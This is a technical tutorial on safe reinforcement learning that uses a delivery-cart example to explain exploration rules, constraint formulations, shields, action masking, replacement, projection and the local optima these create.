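# Choosing among safe actions in reinforcement learning: exploration, randomness and local optima

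## What does a safety constraint change about exploration?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes the result, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. García and Fernández (2015), who surveyed the field of safe reinforcement learning, define it as learning to maximise expected reward in problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints also matters, whether during learning, in later use, or both. Safety is harder to ensure during learning, because an agent that learns by trial and error makes mistakes. Under a safety constraint, the agent has to choose among the actions it is allowed to try, and it learns little or nothing about the rest.

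### A cart with two routes

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. "Markov" means that what happens next depends on the current state and not on earlier ones. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, describes this simplification as the absence of memory.

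For example, a delivery cart might start each run at a fork in a warehouse, where it chooses between a corridor and a shortcut across a wet floor. The corridor always takes it to the loading bay in three steps. The shortcut takes it there in one step 95% of the time, but otherwise the cart skids into a spill and stays there for four steps before the run ends. The cart gets a reward of 10 for reaching the bay and no other reward.

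A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probabilities of taking each action. "Always take the corridor" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin at the fork". To compare policies, the agent adds up rewards with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The value $V^\pi(s)$ of a state is the expected sum when the agent starts in s and follows policy π. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected sum when it first takes action a and then follows π. With γ = 0.9, the corridor has an action value of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, and the shortcut has an action value of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. A policy that takes the shortcut with probability p has value 8.1 + 1.4p, which is highest at p = 1, so a cart with no safety constraint should always take the shortcut across the wet floor.

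### Why a learner tries actions that look worse

The cart does not start out knowing these numbers. Suppose it tries each route once and happens to skid. Its estimates are now 8.1 for the corridor and 0 for the shortcut. Greedy selection takes the action with the highest estimated value:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s,a')$$

A greedy cart will use the corridor on every later run. Its estimate for the shortcut is badly wrong, but only another trip across the wet floor could correct it, so the cart permanently loses 1.4 per run. This is the usual argument for exploration, which means choosing actions for the information they might provide as well as for their estimated reward.

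The simplest remedy is ε-greedy selection. With probability ε the agent picks an action uniformly at random, and otherwise it picks the greedy one. With k actions available, the greedy action has probability 1 − ε + ε/k and every other action has probability ε/k. Softmax selection, also called Boltzmann exploration, lets the estimates set the odds:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp(\hat{Q}(s,a)/\tau)}{\sum_b \exp(\hat{Q}(s,b)/\tau)}$$

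The temperature τ controls how evenly softmax spreads probability across the actions. Softmax is almost greedy when τ is near zero and almost uniform when τ is high. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compares softmax with ε-greedy on a problem with two actions, using τ = 1 and ε = 0.1. When the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1, softmax picks the worse-looking action 45% of the time and ε-greedy picks it 5% of the time. When the estimates are 1 and 9, softmax practically never picks the worse-looking action, but ε-greedy still picks it 5% of the time.

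So softmax responds to the size of the gap between the estimates, while ε-greedy responds only to their order. This is often an advantage for softmax, but not for the unlucky cart. With estimates of 8.1 and 0, the cart would retry the shortcut in about 3 of 10,000 runs under softmax, compared with 500 under ε-greedy.

Neither rule is efficient. Murphy points out that ε-greedy keeps trying every action at a fixed minimum rate unless ε is reduced over time, and that it can make an agent change course repeatedly without getting anywhere. The textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* warns that random exploration can take far too long to reach the interesting parts of a problem. It describes an alternative in which all estimates start high, so that even a greedy agent tries actions it has not tried before. The drawback is that an agent can overrate some actions for a long time without real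 evidence.

### When trying things does damage

Each retry of the shortcut also risks a skid. An ε-greedy cart that currently prefers the corridor takes the shortcut on one run in 20 and skids on one run in 400. A warehouse may accept that failure rate, but a helicopter operator would not.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, an early workshop paper by Moldovan and Abbeel, gives the example of a helicopter practising an aerobatic manoeuvre that it learned by watching an expert. The helicopter must vary its flying to learn more about its own dynamics, but crashes are expensive, so its owners accept only a low probability of one. The paper also gives a reason why ordinary exploration methods fail here. The guarantees of most such methods assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. This assumption fails if the agent can break something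 or fall into a hole it can't get out of.

One experiment uses a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5. The agent can drop down any cliff but cannot climb more than one level at a time, and it sees only the heights of neighbouring squares. A standard explorer, which earns a bonus for uncovering unknown squares, got stuck in regions it could not leave. The safe explorer moved only where the map known so far guaranteed a way back, and it revealed the whole region connected to its starting point. A couple of small maps are weak evidence about performance in general, but they show clearly how an agent can be cautious and still explore every area from which it can return.

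In *Safe exploration of state and action spaces in reinforcement learning*, García and Fernández (2012) warn that ε-greedy exploration could crash a helicopter constantly. They argue that without prior knowledge, an agent has to visit a harmful state before it can label that state harmful. Their own method starts with a safe but mediocre controller and adds a little random noise to its actions. When the agent reaches a state too far from any it remembers, the original controller takes over and steers it back to familiar ground. Without noise, the agent neither crashes nor improves, while more noise leads to more discoveries but a higher chance of damage.

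*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) traces interest in risk back at least to 1994. It also distinguishes two kinds of methods. Some treat safety as a soft constraint, so the agent may try anything at first and usually settles on safer behaviour later. Others restrict the agent's actions from the first step, with either a probabilistic or an absolute guarantee of safety. This distinction matters throughout the subject because a limit on the finished policy does not limit how many accidents the agent has during training.

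### Three kinds of constraint

What counts as unsafe depends on how the designer writes the constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common formulations. Three kinds matter most for choosing among safe actions.

A state-wise constraint permits or forbids each action in each state, whatever the policy does elsewhere. A common form requires the cost of an action to stay at or below a threshold at every step, $c(s_t,a_t) \le d$, with probability 1. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives a minimum distance from obstacles and a maximum drug dose per step as examples.

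A failure-probability constraint requires the probability of entering an unsafe state at least once during the whole run to stay below a limit δ.

An expected-cost budget also covers the whole run, but it limits an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Here $\gamma_c$ is a discount factor for costs. A decision problem with such a budget is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Limits on failure probability and budgets are both start-state constraints, because they apply to the policy as a whole from the starting state rather than to each action separately.

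These constraints can differ widely, as the cart example shows. Suppose the state-wise rule forbids any action that might end in the spill, the failure limit allows a 10% chance of ever entering the spill, and the budget allows 0.1 expected steps in it, without discounting.

| Policy | State-wise rule | Failure probability (limit 0.10) | Expected steps in the spill (budget 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
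| Always corridor | passes | 0, passes | 0, passes |
| Coin toss at the fork | fails | 0.025, passes | 0.10, passes |
| Always shortcut | fails | 0.05, passes | 0.05 × 4 = 0.20, fails |

"Always shortcut" passes the failure limit because a skid is rare. It fails the budget because a skid, once it happens, lasts four steps.

With the same limit, the start-state constraint on the expected number of unsafe steps implies the one on the probability of failure, but not the reverse. A run that enters the spill spends at least one step there, so the probability of failure cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. Failure probabilities are hard to handle directly, so researchers use this inequality to replace them with a sum of costs, as the survey by Wachi and colleagues describes. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) for each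 unsafe step and −δ/(T+1) for each safe one, over a run of T+1 steps. Without discounting, the costs add up to the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If their expected total is at most zero, the failure probability is at most δ.

The converse does not hold. With δ = 0.10, the expected total for "always shortcut" is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. This is above zero, so the test rejects the policy even though its true failure probability is half the limit. The substitution errs on the safe side, but it rules out some good policies.

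Budgets are popular mainly because costs add up in the same way as rewards, so algorithms built for rewards need little change. Their weakness is that they limit only an average. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Mars rovers, where one violation may end the mission and a good average over many missions doesn't make up for the loss. State-wise constraints suit such cases better, but they are much harder to satisfy because the agent has to stay within bounds at every step, whatever happens by chance.

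Some limits on total cost can become limits on single steps. If the total must stay under a cap on every run, and not merely on average, the agent can track how much of the cap remains and refuse any action whose cost exceeds that amount. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this conversion works. Their result doesn't cover the ordinary budget on expected cost. The coin toss shows why that budget is hard to convert, since it allows the shortcut half of the time and so the shortcut can't simply be labeled safe or unsafe.

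### Safe actions, and actions that a test can certify

Under a state-wise constraint, each state has a set of truly safe actions. The agent rarely knows this set. It has a test, and the safe action set from which it chooses contains the actions that the test permits. Krasowski and colleagues write the relation as

$$A_\varphi(s) \subseteq A_s(s) \subseteq A$$

where $A$ holds all actions, $A_s(s)$ the truly safe ones and $A_\varphi(s)$ those that the test φ can certify. The test typically computes a generous estimate of all the states an action could lead to. It then checks that each of them is safe and that each leaves at least one certified action for the next step. Because the estimate errs on the large side, the test may reject a safe action but never accepts an unsafe one, provided that its model covers everything relevant to safety.

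Often there is no such model, and the agent has to learn the test from data. In the method of Wachi and colleagues, the agent keeps an estimate μ of each action's cost and a margin Γ for its uncertainty, and it permits an action only if μ + Γ is within the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.10 and an action's estimated cost is 0.06. The test rejects the action when the margin is 0.05 but accepts it once more data have reduced the margin to 0.03, even though the action itself has not changed. When no action passes, the method relies on an emergency stop that returns the agent to its starting state.

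The usual selection rules still apply when the agent can choose only from actions certified as safe. Greedy selection takes the certified action with the highest estimated value, and ε-greedy selection draws its random action uniformly from the certified ones. *Don't do it* (2022) proposes two variants of a "safe ε-greedy" rule, one that checks only the random moves and one that checks every move during training. Checking only the random moves can let through a dangerous greedy action. Designers can restrict the agent to certified actions by masking (offering only safe actions), replacement (swapping an unsafe action for a safe one) or projection (moving an unsafe action to the nearest safe one).

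Choosing randomly within the safe set never directly tries an action outside it. If the safety test excludes the shortcut, the cart has only one action left at the fork, so the value of ε makes no difference there. An overcautious test therefore deprives the agent of both the excluded action's reward and the experience that might have shown the exclusion to be unnecessary. Safe-set expansion addresses this problem by using data from permitted actions to certify further ones.

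### Local optima, and three jobs for randomness

A global optimum is a safe policy that performs at least as well as every other safe policy. A local optimum is a safe policy that no permitted small change improves, although a better safe policy exists. Identifying a local optimum therefore requires specifying which changes are permitted.

Whether a policy is a local optimum can depend on what counts as a small change. The cart has a budget of 0.10 expected steps in the spill, and its "always corridor" policy is worth 8.1. If a change must swap one action for another outright, the only available swap leads to "always shortcut", which breaks the budget, so the cart is stuck at a local optimum. If a change can instead shift a probability by 0.01, the cart can take the shortcut in one run out of a hundred, which raises the value to 8.114 and uses 0.002 of the budget. Further changes of the same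 size keep raising the value until the policy reaches the coin toss, worth 8.8, where the budget runs out.

Real algorithms have the same dependence. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's numerical parameters in small steps, and for many common types of policy they provably reach a local optimum with respect to those adjustments. Moldovan and Abbeel encountered the same issue in planning safe exploration, a problem they showed to be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their approximate method improves a policy in rounds. Without a limit on how much the policy can change per round, the method could oscillate among arbitrarily bad policies. A limit that shrinks over the rounds guarantees that it converges, but only to a local optimum.

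Random choice comes up as a remedy at several points in this story, and it does different work in each.

- **Gathering information.** The cart's occasional trip across the wet floor corrects a wrong estimate. Once the estimates are accurate, this use is over.
- **Leaving a local optimum in a search.** An algorithm that improves policies by small changes can stall even when it knows everything about the warehouse. A random jump to a different policy may get it moving again. The jump can take place entirely inside the computation, without the cart ever acting at random.
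- **Forming part of the best policy.** Under the budget, the best policy for the cart is the coin toss. More knowledge or a better search would not remove the coin.

People confuse two of these purposes because one procedure can serve both. Murphy describes a variant of ε-greedy in which the agent repeats its randomly chosen action for several steps in a row, and notes that this can help it escape from local minima. Repeating the action gives the agent new data and also moves it away from its current behavior. If the variant scores higher than plain greedy selection, we can't tell from the score alone which effect was responsible.

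A cleaner comparison would give the agent the true transition probabilities, rewards and costs, so that it has nothing left to learn by exploring. If randomness still helps, the next step would be to replace the step-by-step search with one that compares all safe policies. Any remaining advantage comes from the randomness of the policy itself, rather than from exploration or the search method.

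## How does an agent pick an action once unsafe ones are ruled out?

A safety test can remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses, or check the chosen action afterwards and change it if necessary. Either way, the agent takes only actions that pass the test, but the method affects how often it takes each safe action and what it can learn from the result.

### Shields

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) developed two kinds of "shield" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions at every step. A post-posed shield is a safety filter that lets the agent propose any action and substitutes a safe one only if the proposal is unsafe.

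The running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open inflow valve adds 1 to 2 litres per second, the outflow removes 0 to 1, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres.

To find such rules in advance, the designer treats the task as a game in which the controller picks actions and the environment picks the worst outcomes that a rough model of the tank allows. An algorithm computes all the situations from which the controller can stay safe indefinitely. The shield permits every action that is certain to lead to one of these situations and blocks the rest. The model can leave out everything irrelevant to safety, such as how the heater's energy use depends on the water level,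 which the agent still has to learn.

Ruling out unsafe actions can leave several safe ones, so the agent needs a further rule to choose among them. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026), for example, defines post-posed shields that can return the whole set of permitted alternatives when they reject an action.

### Masking

Masking sets the probability of every uncertified action to zero and scales up the rest until they sum to one. Krasowski and colleagues write the masked policy as

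$$\pi_m(a|s) = \varphi(s,a)\,\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\sum_{b \in A_\varphi(s)} \pi(b|s)}$$

where φ(s,a) is 1 for a certified action and 0 for any other. Suppose a policy gives an unsafe action probability 0.60 and gives three safe actions, A, B and C, probabilities 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. The safe actions sum to 0.40, so masking gives them 0.75, 0.225 and 0.025. A was 30 times as likely as C before masking and is still 30 times as likely afterwards.

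Agents that learn action values need the mask in their updates as well as in their choices. Q-learning, the standard method of this kind, corrects its estimate by the error

$$r + \gamma \max_{a' \in A_\varphi(s')} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

where s′ is the next state and the maximum covers only certified actions. Suppose the next state offers a safe action with an estimated value of 8 and a forbidden one whose estimate happens to be 20. With γ = 0.9, the agent should add 7.2 to the reward. Without the mask it would add 18, and since it never takes the forbidden action, no experience would ever correct the 20.

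*Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) notes that, according to theoretical work by Huang and Ontañón, policy-gradient methods still converge under masking, though in general only to a local optimum. The main practical drawback of masking is that the test has to run on every action in advance. In civil engineering, where an action refines a design, checking a single action may take extensive simulation. If the test can certify only one or two actions in the time available, the agent has too few options to learn from.

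### Replacement

Replacement checks only the action that the policy proposes:

$$a^\varphi = \begin{cases} a \sim \pi(a|s), & \text{if } \varphi(s,a)=1 \\ \psi(s), & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $a^\varphi$ is the action the agent executes, and ψ is the rule that supplies a substitute. The substitute can be a uniformly random safe action or a fixed failsafe action, such as braking. Alshiekh and colleagues propose that the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield picks the first safe one. If every action on the list is unsafe, the shield picks a safe action that isn't on it.

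In the example, the substitution rule redistributes a probability of 0.60. A uniform draw adds 0.20 to the probability of each safe action. If the agent always substitutes its most likely safe action, A receives all 0.60. A failsafe rule gives all 0.60 to the action the designer chose, which might be C.

| Rule | A | B | C | Average visits to the state until the agent first tries C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
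| Masking | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.025 | 40 |
| Random safe replacement | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 4.8 |
| Most likely safe replacement | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Failsafe replacement by C | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 1.6 |

With the same policy and the same safe actions, the rarest action can thus end up anywhere from very rare to dominant, depending on how unsafe choices are replaced. After 100 visits, an agent that always falls back on A still has a 37% chance of never having tried C. The chance is 8% with masking and practically zero with random replacement. Ranked replacement can still give C more chances, however. If the agent draws its next choice from its policy instead of always choosing A, the probability of A is 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.75, the same as with masking.

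Random replacement also has a close relation to ε-greedy selection. If u is the probability of an unsafe proposal and k is the number of safe actions, the agent's behaviour is

$$(1-u)\,\pi_m(a|s) + \frac{u}{k}$$

for each safe action a. The agent follows the masked policy with probability 1 − u and picks uniformly with probability u. In ε-greedy selection, a designer sets the corresponding rate ε. Here the rate is a by-product of how often the policy proposes something unsafe. It is 60% in the example and falls to zero if the policy stops making unsafe proposals, whether or not the agent has explored enough by then. A policy that keeps making them keeps acting at random. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that random replacement encourages exploration at the expense of using what the agent already knows.

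A failsafe action is quick to obtain. In complex situations there may be no time to compute the safe action set, so a backup controller is the only feasible source of a substitute. According to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the fallback action of a post-posed shield may be safe but perform poorly, and a shield that intervenes only at the last moment can make the system oscillate at the edge of the safe region.

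### Projection

Projection moves an unsafe proposal to the nearest certified action:

$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{\hat a}\ \mathrm{dist}(a,\hat a) \quad \text{subject to } \varphi(s,\hat a)=1$$

Projection requires a meaningful distance between actions, so it appears mostly in tasks with continuous actions, such as setting a speed or motor torque. Actions like "brake" and "turn left" have no such distance between them.

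Designers commonly express the safety condition in one of two ways. A control barrier function translates limits on the state, such as a minimum distance from a wall, into limits on the current action. For many systems, the agent can then find the nearest safe action by solving a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Model predictive control searches for a short sequence of actions that starts close to the proposal and ends in a region where a known controller can keep the system safe. If it finds no such sequence, the agent continues with the plan from the previous step.

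Suppose the delivery cart can safely drive at any speed from 0 to 1 metre per second, and its policy draws speeds from a normal distribution with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.2. Half of the proposed speeds exceed the limit. Projection lowers these to 1.0, so the cart drives at the limit on half of its runs and below 0.5 metres per second on only 0.6%.

The continuous form of masking cuts off the unsafe half of the distribution and rescales the rest, so it puts no lump of probability on the limit. It produces speeds below 0.5 on 1.2% of runs, compared with about 26% for random replacement, because random replacement spreads the unsafe half evenly over the whole safe interval. Projection explores the edge of the safe set heavily and the interior very little. This suits a task whose best safe action is at the edge, but it can delay learning when that action is in the interior.

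### What goes into the learning update

When a filter intervenes, the agent executes a different action from the one it proposed, and both actions are recorded. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to learn from such a step, all of which use the state that actually followed as the next state.

| Name | Action in the update | Reward in the update |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | proposed | received |
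| Adaption penalty | proposed | received, with a penalty for an unsafe proposal |
| Safe action | executed | received |
| Both | proposed in one update, executed in another | with the penalty for the proposed action, without it for the executed one |

Which action to record depends partly on the learning algorithm. On-policy methods improve a policy using actions drawn from that same policy. With random replacement, the agent in the earlier example executes C on 21% of its visits, although its policy gives C a probability of only 1%. An on-policy update that records the executed actions would therefore count C 21 times as often as the policy chooses it. Recording the proposed action avoids this mismatch. Off-policy methods such as Q-learning can learn from actions from any source, so they can record the executed action, which is the one that led to the reward.

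If the agent records only the action it proposed, an unsafe action gets credit for whatever its substitute achieves. Suppose the safe actions A, B and C are worth 10, 6 and 2. If the shield picks the substitute at random, an unsafe proposal is worth 6 on average, and the agent learns to prefer A. If the shield always substitutes A, an unsafe proposal is also worth 10, and the agent has no reason to stop making it. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this outcome because the shield makes such proposals harmless. They also consider punishing unsafe proposals, but this doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids them. With either approach, the shield has to stay on after training.

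Of the eight general-purpose projection methods that Krasowski and colleagues list, four add a penalty, three learn naively and one records the safe action. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* argues against using the reward to teach an agent which actions are permitted, because this mixes a fact known for certain with a noisy signal. This objection is strongest when only the penalty keeps the agent from forbidden actions. When a filter is also in place, the penalty only discourages the agent from proposing actions that the filter would have to change anyway.

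Penalties matter more if the filter will later be removed. *CBF-RL* (2025) compares simulated robots trained with a safety filter, with a safety term in the reward, with both, or with neither. The policy trained with only the filter worked well while the filter was active but much worse without it. The policy trained with both could still reach its goal without the filter. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) points out that if the filter is added only after training, the agent may already have learned an unsafe strategy that conflicts with it. The filter's corrections can then lower the agent's performance more than if it had trained with the filter on.

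### How projection can remove the gradient

Many agents for continuous tasks have two parts. An actor, usually a neural network with parameters θ, proposes an action, and a critic estimates the action's value. The agent improves the actor by following the gradient, which indicates how the estimated value would change with a small change in each parameter. If a projection sits between the actor and the world, the chain rule gives

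$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a^\varphi}\cdot\frac{\partial a^\varphi}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta}$$

Suppose the best speed for the cart is 0.7, but the actor proposes 1.3 and the filter reduces this to 1.0. The critic correctly estimates that a speed slightly below 1.0 would be better. But the filter would also reduce proposals of 1.29 and 1.31 to 1.0, so the middle factor of the gradient is zero, and so is the whole gradient. Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021) call this the zero-gradient problem in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*. The cart is at a local optimum with respect to the actor's parameters, because no small adjustment to them changes its speed.

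When actions have several dimensions, projecting an unsafe action onto the safe set removes only the component of the gradient perpendicular to the set's boundary, as Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) show in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A cart that proposes too high a speed could still learn to steer better, but not to slow down. If the whole gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, learning stops.

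Lin and colleagues observed vanishing gradients in a simulated bike-sharing system, where the agent distributes 150 bikes among five stations. They measured gradients on both sides of a projection layer. The gradients with respect to the safe action never vanished, while those with respect to the actor's proposal were mostly close to zero. Only the layer separates the two measurements, so the projection shrank the gradients. The problem can be especially severe early in training, when an actor's proposals tend to lie far outside the safe set.

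Random variation in the proposals can restore part of the signal, and it helps a policy close to the safe set far more than one well outside it. Suppose the cart's value falls at a constant rate as its speed rises from 0.7 to 1.0, and the actor adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to its average proposal of 1.3. About 7% of proposals then fall below 1.0, and the agent can learn from their higher value. Its average gradient is about 7% of what it would be if every proposal fell on the slope. With an average proposal of 1.6, it is only about 0.1%.

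### Learning without a gradient through the filter

Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by never calculating the projection's derivative. Their method adapts the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, an older technique for optimisation under constraints. It first projects the proposal a to a safe action Π(a), and then finds the safe action c that lies furthest in the direction the critic recommends:

$$c = \arg\max_{b \in A_\varphi(s)} \langle b,\ \nabla_a Q(s,a)|_{a=\Pi(a)}\rangle$$

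Next it moves a fraction α of the way from Π(a) to c. The result is a reference action:

$$a_{\text{ref}} = \Pi(a) + \alpha\,(c - \Pi(a))$$

Finally, it trains the actor to reduce the squared distance between its proposal and the reference. For the cart, the proposal is 1.3, its projection is 1.0 and the critic assigns higher value to lower speeds, so c = 0. With α = 0.1, the reference is 0.9, and the actor's output moves from 1.3 towards 0.9. The filter still guarantees safety, but the update no longer depends on the filter's slope.

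Lin and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of states and exact action values, a version of this method never makes the policy worse and converges to a stationary point, where the critic's gradient gives no direction for further improvement within the safe set. The proof assumes that rewards and transition probabilities change smoothly with the action. The method solves the problem that projection creates, but it can still end at an ordinary local optimum instead of the best safe policy.

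A simpler remedy is to penalise the distance between the proposal and the executed action. Walter and colleagues add the term

$$c_d\,\lVert a^\varphi - a\rVert^2$$

to the actor's loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. For a proposal of 1.3, the term is 0.09 times $c_d$, and it shrinks as the proposal approaches 1.0. This draws the actor back to the edge of the safe set, where the critic's advice can take effect again. The coefficient $c_d$ has to be large enough to move the actor but small enough not to outweigh the task.

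### Safeguarding the environment or the policy

The derivative of a filter matters only if the designer treats the filter as part of the policy. The designer can instead treat it as part of the environment, so that the agent learns from experience what happens when it proposes an action such as 1.3. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches and proves that, under mild assumptions, they have the same optimal values, so neither limits what a perfect learner could achieve.

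The difference arises during learning. Projection maps many unsafe proposals to the same safe action, which the paper calls action aliasing. If the filter is part of the policy, aliasing makes part of the gradient exactly zero. If the filter is part of the environment, the critic has to learn that all those proposals have the same value, so its estimates become roughly flat outside the safe set. The actor then also gets little guidance, but usually some, because the critic's estimates are only approximate.

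In experiments, Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy than when it was part of the environment. With a suitable penalty, however, the policy approach could match or outperform an improved version of the environment approach. Placing the filter in the environment is practical because it leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, while differentiating through a filter requires solving an optimisation problem and computing its sensitivities at each step.

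Walter and colleagues extended the policy approach to differentiable simulators, in which the agent can calculate how an action affects the reward instead of estimating it from samples. Work on such methods continues with *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions* (2026), which trains controllers together with layers based on control barrier functions. The paper calls integrating safety filters into training efficiently and reliably a central challenge for the field.

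### Masking continuous actions

Continuous masking avoids aliasing by giving different proposals different safe actions. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, propose three ways to do this. Their ray mask draws a line from the centre c of the safe set through the proposal and shrinks the distance along it:

$$a^\varphi = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{safe}}(a)}{\lambda_{\text{all}}(a)}\,(a-c)$$

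Here $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ is the distance along that line from the centre to the edge of the safe set, and $\lambda_{\text{all}}$ is the distance along it from the centre to the edge of the full action range.

Suppose the cart's actor can propose any speed from −1 to 2, where negative speeds mean reversing. The safe interval from 0 to 1 has its centre at 0.5, so the mask divides every distance from 0.5 by 3. A proposal of 1.3 becomes 0.767, and 1.31 becomes 0.770. The executed action changes whenever the proposal does, so the gradient still reaches the actor, at a third of its original size. Stolz and colleagues also prove that the ray mask does not change the form of the policy gradient for random policies. Existing algorithms can therefore keep recording the original proposal, whether the mask counts as part of the policy or of the environment.

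The disadvantage of the ray mask is that it also changes safe proposals. If the actor proposes 0.8, the cart drives at 0.6. Walter and colleagues propose a curved version that changes safe proposals less, turning 0.8 into 0.77. But it weakens the gradient for unsafe proposals (at 1.3 the slope falls from 0.33 to 0.15), so they recommend combining it with the distance penalty. They also tried ignoring the mask's slope during learning and passing the critic's gradient straight through. This is faster and works if the best action overall is safe. If it isn't, the policy can settle on an action at the edge of the safe set that isn't the best safe one.

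The second method, the generator mask, applies to safe sets that designers can describe as a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed directions, with every weight between −1 and 1. The agent chooses the weights, and every permitted combination gives a safe action. When there are more weights than action dimensions, different combinations can produce the same action.

The distributional mask cuts off the policy's probability distribution at the edge of the safe set and leaves the relative odds of safe actions unchanged. The resulting distribution has no simple formula in several dimensions, so Stolz and colleagues sample from it with a random walk and ignore part of the gradient. This took about 170 times as long as ordinary training in a task with six action dimensions. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2025) offers a shortcut for policies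 that draw each action dimension independently from a normal distribution. If the safe set is a box, the agent can cut off each dimension's distribution separately, sample from the result directly and calculate exactly how random the policy is.

All three masks of Stolz and colleagues require a convex safe set, meaning that any action between two safe ones must also be safe. The safe set of a cart heading for a pillar is not convex, because the cart can safely steer left or right but not drive straight on. To use one of these masks, the designer would have to offer the agent only the left-hand actions or only the right-hand ones.

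## When does a safety constraint create local optima?

A safety constraint creates no local optima if it gives each state a fixed set of safe actions and the agent knows a finite model of its world. Local optima arise when the safety of an action in one state depends on what the policy does elsewhere, or when the agent can represent only some of the safe policies.

### Fixed safe action sets

Suppose every state s has a fixed, non-empty safe action set $A_\varphi(s)$, and the agent knows all rewards and transition probabilities. The Bellman operator T takes a guess V at the value of every state and produces a new guess by looking one step ahead:

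$$(TV)(s) = \max_{a \in A_\varphi(s)} \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

If two guesses V and W differ by at most D in any state, then for each action the expression in brackets differs by at most γD, because the rewards cancel and the probabilities sum to one. The maximum of several numbers can't change by more than the largest change among them, so TV and TW also differ by at most γD. T is therefore a contraction, and applying it repeatedly leads from any starting guess to the same fixed point V*, the value of the best safe policy. With γ = 0.9, a starting error of 10 falls below 0.1 after 44 rounds.

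The proof never uses the contents of the safe sets. It needs only the same actions to be available whatever the guess.

Policy iteration reaches the same result by improving a policy directly. It computes the value of the current policy and then, in each state, switches to the safe action with the highest action value. Such switches never lower the value of any state. If no switch helps, then

$$V^\pi(s) = \max_{a \in A_\varphi(s)} Q^\pi(s,a)$$

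in every state. This makes $V^\pi$ a fixed point of T, and V* is the only one. A safe policy that no single switch improves is therefore already the best safe policy. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies and every round improves on the last, greedy policy iteration must arrive there.

This result also applies when the safe action set depends on both state and time, if time is counted as part of the state. Gan and Mandal (2026) note in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that a constraint that must hold with certainty at every time step often amounts to a safe action set of this kind. The result doesn't protect an agent with wrong estimates, such as the cart that skidded on its first trip across the wet floor.

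### Two sites and one failure limit

Now suppose the cart visits two sites in turn and chooses a risky or a careful option at each. Each risky option adds an independent 0.1 chance of failure. The reward for the risky option is 5 at the first site and 8 at the second, whether or not anything fails, and the reward for the careful option is always 0. The cart observes failures only after the run, and rewards are not discounted. The probability of at least one failure may not exceed 0.1.

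| Site one | Site two | Reward | Failure probability | Limit of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 0 | 0 | passes |
| risky | careful | 5 | 0.10 | passes |
| careful | risky | 8 | 0.10 | passes |
| risky | risky | 13 | 0.19 | fails |

A cart that follows "risky, careful" earns 5. If it adds the second risk, its failure probability rises to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which breaks the limit. If it drops the first risk, it earns nothing. The best of these policies is "careful, risky", which earns 8, but switching to it requires both changes at once. "Risky, careful" is therefore a local optimum with respect to changes at one site.

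Whether a search gets stuck in this way depends on where it starts and the order in which it works. From "careful, careful", the best single change reaches 8. A search that chooses an action for the first site before considering the second reaches 5 and stays there. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) proves convergence to a local maximum, but not to a global one, for deterministic policies under a constraint that also applies from the starting state.

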